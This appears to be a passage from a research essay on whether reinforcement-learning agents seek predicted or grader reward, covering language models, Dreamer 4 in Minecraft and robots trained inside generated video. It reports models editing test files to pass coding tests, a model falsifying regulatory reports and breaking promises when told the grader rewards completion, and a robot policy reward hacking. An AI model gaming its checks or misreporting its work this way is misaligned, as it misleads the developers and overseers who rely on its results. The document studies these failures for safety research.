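| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
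|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second. In the late version, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one matter of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the trained Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

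This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a network pursue what it believes earns reward instead of what it believes its developers want. But it comes from a single training run of one model family, and the documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. The measure also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

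### Why a small actor is different

Little of this carries over to a small actor that plays games or moves a simulated robot. A language model has read about graders and training before its reinforcement learning starts, and its coding tasks contain many hints about what earns a high score, so it can represent the grader as something separate from the task. A Dreamer actor receives only a latent state and can't read documents about its reward head. The image of a maze doesn't show the reward head either, so there is no obvious reason for the latent state to represent it.

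The language-model experiment changes a belief without rewarding any behaviour. Altering the reward head would not be an equivalent test, because a frozen actor does not use the head, and an actor that trains on the altered head changes its behaviour whatever it was seeking before.

A tester could put a sign in each maze showing whether cheese or a gem earns the reward, to try to give the actor something like a belief. The actor would probably learn to obey the sign after enough mazes, but this would not show that it sought reward, because the sign would be one more visible thing that goes with reward, like the wall behind the coin.

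Edits to the network might transfer to a Dreamer actor better than documents would. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A similar edit to a Dreamer actor would first require finding a representation of predicted reward in it.

The document method suits language-model agents trained on predicted reward, such as the research agents of Yang and colleagues, whose world model predicts how well a piece of code would score. One copy of the agent could be given documents stating that one style of code scores higher with the predictor and another scores higher in real runs, while a second copy could be given documents stating the reverse. An agent that consistently chose the style it was told scores higher with the predictor would come close to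 seeking predicted reward in the motivational sense.

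## Large agents and robots trained in imagination

Several large systems trained in imagination have done well at the real task. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, and robots have become better at physical tasks by practising inside generated video. A strong tendency to chase false predictions should have made these systems do badly, because a long task gives a policy many chances to run into its model's errors. In some of the robot studies, however, policies did pursue false successes along the way.

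### How Dreamer 4 learns what earns reward

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that paid players had recorded for OpenAI. The recordings include video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a yes-or-no reward for completing it.

They first trained the world model to predict the video. They then added a policy head, which imitates the players' actions, and a reward head. Both read hₜ, the network's summary of the current situation and task. The reward head's loss is

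loss = −Σ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), summed from n = 0 to 8

so it learns to predict the reward now and at each of the next eight steps. All of these rewards come from things the players did, and the agent makes no real visits during training that could correct an overestimate.

The design also guards against false successes in other ways. Half of the training sequences at this stage show players completing one of the tasks, which gives the heads more examples of success. But the video prediction trains only on the other half, an ordinary sample of play, "to avoid optimistic generations". A model trained mostly on successful mining might predict ore too often. The video prediction also has no access to the task. Otherwise it could learn that recordings labelled as diamond mining tend to contain diamonds, and predict one whatever the agent did.

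### What keeps the policy near recorded play

For each imagined state s, the penalty that keeps the policy close to its frozen imitation copy is

0.3 × Σ π(a|s) ln[ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ], summed over actions a

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose the frozen copy chooses an action 40 per cent of the time and training raises that to 80 per cent, with the other actions shrinking in proportion. The sum is then about 0.33. Raising an action from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent makes it about 2.8, more than eight times as much. The policy can therefore shift quite cheaply between things that players often did, but it pays heavily for adopting something they almost never did.

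The imagined rollouts also start from recorded situations and are short, so the policy would have little time to find any trick that no player tried.

### Success rates against imitation alone

Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in the actual game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes. Each began in a new random world with an empty inventory, and a fixed list of tasks told the agent what to work on next. The comparison is with the same agent before imagination training:

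| Item obtained | Imitation alone | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The gain on iron pickaxes is far too large to be chance. In the episodes where it succeeded, the agent also made one faster, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. The small drops on easy items could well be chance. The diamond result is seven episodes against none, so it shows that the agent can get a diamond but is weak evidence of how much imagination training helped with that last step.

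Training Dreamer 4 on predicted reward raised its real reward, most of all where imitation was weak. A similar result from an earlier Dreamer agent would be weaker evidence that predicted and real reward agree, because those agents kept collecting experience that could correct their models. Dreamer 4's predictions must have been good enough from the start, at least in the places the policy went.

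It is harder to tell how much the predictions contributed and how much the penalty did, because Hafner and colleagues report no run without the penalty and don't compare predicted returns with real ones. They state on their project page that the reward model accurately identifies success even in imagined scenarios, but they give no error rate.

The world model makes mistakes. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, which could cause false rewards in tasks about obtaining items. Still, a person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with only five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to "autocomplete" them into a large structure. A policy trained to build inside such a model might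 learn to place a few blocks and wait.

### Robots that practise in generated video

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It usually learns by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, but a physical robot would need many attempts, and someone would have to reset the scene after each one. Researchers have therefore started to replace the robot with a video model, which generates what the cameras would show after each movement. A learned success predictor then judges the generated video, much as Dreamer's reward head scores latent states.

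These video models tend to overpredict success because they learned mostly from successful demonstrations. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the prompt describes a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. The real robot did fail, but the generated video shows a clean lift.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how this affects the apparent success rates of four policies on three simulated two-armed tasks. For an ordinary video model, the line of best fit was

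apparent success = 0.919 × real success + 0.087

According to this line, a policy that always fails appears to succeed about 9 per cent of the time, while the estimated success rate of a nearly perfect policy is about right. After extra training to make the video follow the robot's actions more faithfully, the average error fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, and most of the upward bias disappeared.

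Optimism about bad policies is particularly awkward for reinforcement learning, since bad policies are the ones that need training. Many of these systems use GRPO, an algorithm that runs a group of rollouts from the same starting point and compares them with each other. The advantage of a rollout with reward R is

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If all eight rollouts in a group should count as failures but the model turns one into a false success, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. If the model had scored all eight correctly, their rewards would have been equal and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. On a task that the policy almost always fails, most of the training signal could therefore come from false successes.

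### Retraining the model on the policy's own attempts

This happened to a physical robot arm that had to push a cube into a dustpan. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a video model for the task on up to about 100 recorded attempts, including many near misses. A reward head predicts success or failure from the video model's internal state. On 50 test recordings, its predictions matched the real outcome 78 per cent of the time. For a second task, placing a cup on a plate, they were right 94 per cent of the time.

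After the first round of training in the model, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and explain that the video model did not capture the spatial details of that movement. It is a clear example of seeking predicted reward in the behavioural sense, though they did not count how often it happened. The policy still improved overall, with real successes on the cube task rising from 8 to 12 out of 30.

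Because a fixed model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, they ran this policy on the real robot, added its attempts to the recordings and retrained the video model. The second round of policy training started again from the original imitation policy, so any further gain should come from the better model and not from longer practice. Successes on the cube task rose to 16 out of 30. On the cup task they rose from 4 to 11 after the first round and to 15 after the second. The second round added only four successes on each task, which is the expected direction but could be chance.

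Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with better controls in *WoVR*. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, with the simulator standing in for the real world. Before they retrained the video model, the policy's success inside it could keep rising while its success in the simulator lagged behind. After they retrained the model on attempts by the partly trained policy, the gap narrowed.

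They also checked whether the model had simply needed more data:

| Data for the video model | Success in the simulator |
|---|---|
| None (imitation policy only) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the partly trained one | 82.5% |

A thousand more attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the partly trained policy added 6.7. One would expect this difference if training moves the policy towards situations where the model is wrong.

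Real attempts can also help the policy directly, which makes some headline results harder to interpret. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained their video model on real attempts and trained the policy on both real and generated successes. Success on physical tasks such as stacking blocks and opening books rose by 39.2 points, but they attribute only 11.6 of those points to the generated data.

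### Reducing false successes

The best figures on false successes come from Xu, Hu and colleagues' *World Models Dream of Success* (2026). They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, such as by making the gripper let go too early. They then ran the altered actions to see what really happened, and trained existing world models on the results.

A world model without this training predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 simulated attempts that had failed. With the training, the figure fell to between 30 and 43 per cent across four separate runs. On a physical arm, predictions for failed attempts looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 cases before the training. Afterwards, this happened in 10 of 30 cases for one retrained model and 12 of 30 for another.

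A low rate of false successes can be misleading by itself, because a model that always predicts failure would have none. On one set of long tasks, the models wrongly predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but they also predicted failure for about 99 per cent of successes. Even on the tasks where the remedy worked best, the share of real successes wrongly predicted as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent in the main run. The model became much better at distinguishing success from failure on those tasks, but the robot's success rate did not clearly improve. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning inside the corrected model, so their results concern only its predictions.

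They also compared their altered demonstrations with the same number of fresh failures by the policy. Training on the altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the values the model gave to successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for training on the policy's own failures. This complicates the case for retraining on a policy's own attempts, which show what happens in the situations the policy reaches but may not show which change of action would have turned failure into success.

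Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) link better predictions to better policies in *GroundedDream*. They trained a video model to match recorded attempts in both how objects move and how the scene looks. Given one successful and one failed sequence of actions, the original model scored the failed one higher about 29 per cent of the time, and the improved model did so about 15 per cent of the time. On four physical tasks, reinforcement learning in the original model raised success by 8 points over imitation, while reinforcement learning in the improved model raised it by 20.

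So the model was useful for training even though it got more than a quarter of these comparisons wrong. This fits the earlier point that misranking two policies does harm only if training leads towards the worse one.

Another approach is to leave the video model alone and trust it less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each piece of generated video is, on a scale H from 0 to 1. They then replace the reward R with

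(1 − αH) R

where α sets the strength of the discount. Average success on three sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7 to 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for a version of WoVR that also kept its video model fixed. On a physical robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40.

However, the discount can fail with GRPO. If the only success in a group is false, halving its reward also halves the group's standard deviation, so its advantage stays the same. The discount helps when the group also contains more reliable successes, or when it removes the reward entirely.

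Shorter rollouts also make false successes less likely. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split phone packing into four stages and let the policy practise each separately, starting from recorded situations. Together with their other changes to the video model and to how the policy explores, this raised the success rate from 30 to 75 per cent.

### How much a success rate can rule out

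A false success is a real failure that the world model counts as a success, so a policy's false success rate can't exceed its real failure rate. When Jiang and colleagues started from a policy trained on plenty of demonstrations, their method reached 96 per cent success on LIBERO, so at most 4 per cent of those attempts could be false successes. The limit is 50 per cent for the robot that placed the cup correctly in half of its trials, and 71 per cent for Dreamer 4, which made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of episodes. Most of those failures may have nothing to do with false predictions. One could check by replaying the actions from failed attempts inside the world model and counting how many it scores as successes.

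On six LIBERO tasks, *World-VLA-Loop* raised average success from 82.9 to 95.7 per cent by training on predicted frames and rewards. Training in the simulator itself, with true frames and rewards, reached about 98.6 per cent, though that figure averages over more tasks. Relying on predictions therefore seems to have lowered success by only a few points.

When real experience is scarce, training on predictions can even work better than training directly on that experience. Jiang and colleagues started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task and gave each method 2,500 attempts in the simulator per set of tasks. Training the policy directly on those attempts raised its average success rate from 40.5 to 44.6 per cent. Using them to build a video model and then training the policy in that model raised it to 69.5 per cent.

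None of these figures shows what a policy would do where predicted and real outcomes differ, because the engineers try to remove such cases before the final test. Once the video model had learned that moving in front of the cube doesn't work, pushing the cube properly earned both the predicted reward and the real one. The earlier mistake doesn't show what the policy was seeking either. The policy had practised that movement in a model that rewarded it, so it would have learned the same habit whether it was seeking a high score or trying to move the cube.

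Publication also favours systems that worked, and failures tend to appear only as the problem that a new method solves. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, motivates its method with an agent trained on a nut-assembly task, using a general vision-language model's predictions of success as the reward. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. The agent had no world model, so the success predictor alone was enough to cause the failure.

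Liu, Bai and colleagues left out LIBERO's longest tasks because their generated video degrades badly after about 300 frames. A policy would have had the most false predictions to exploit on those tasks.
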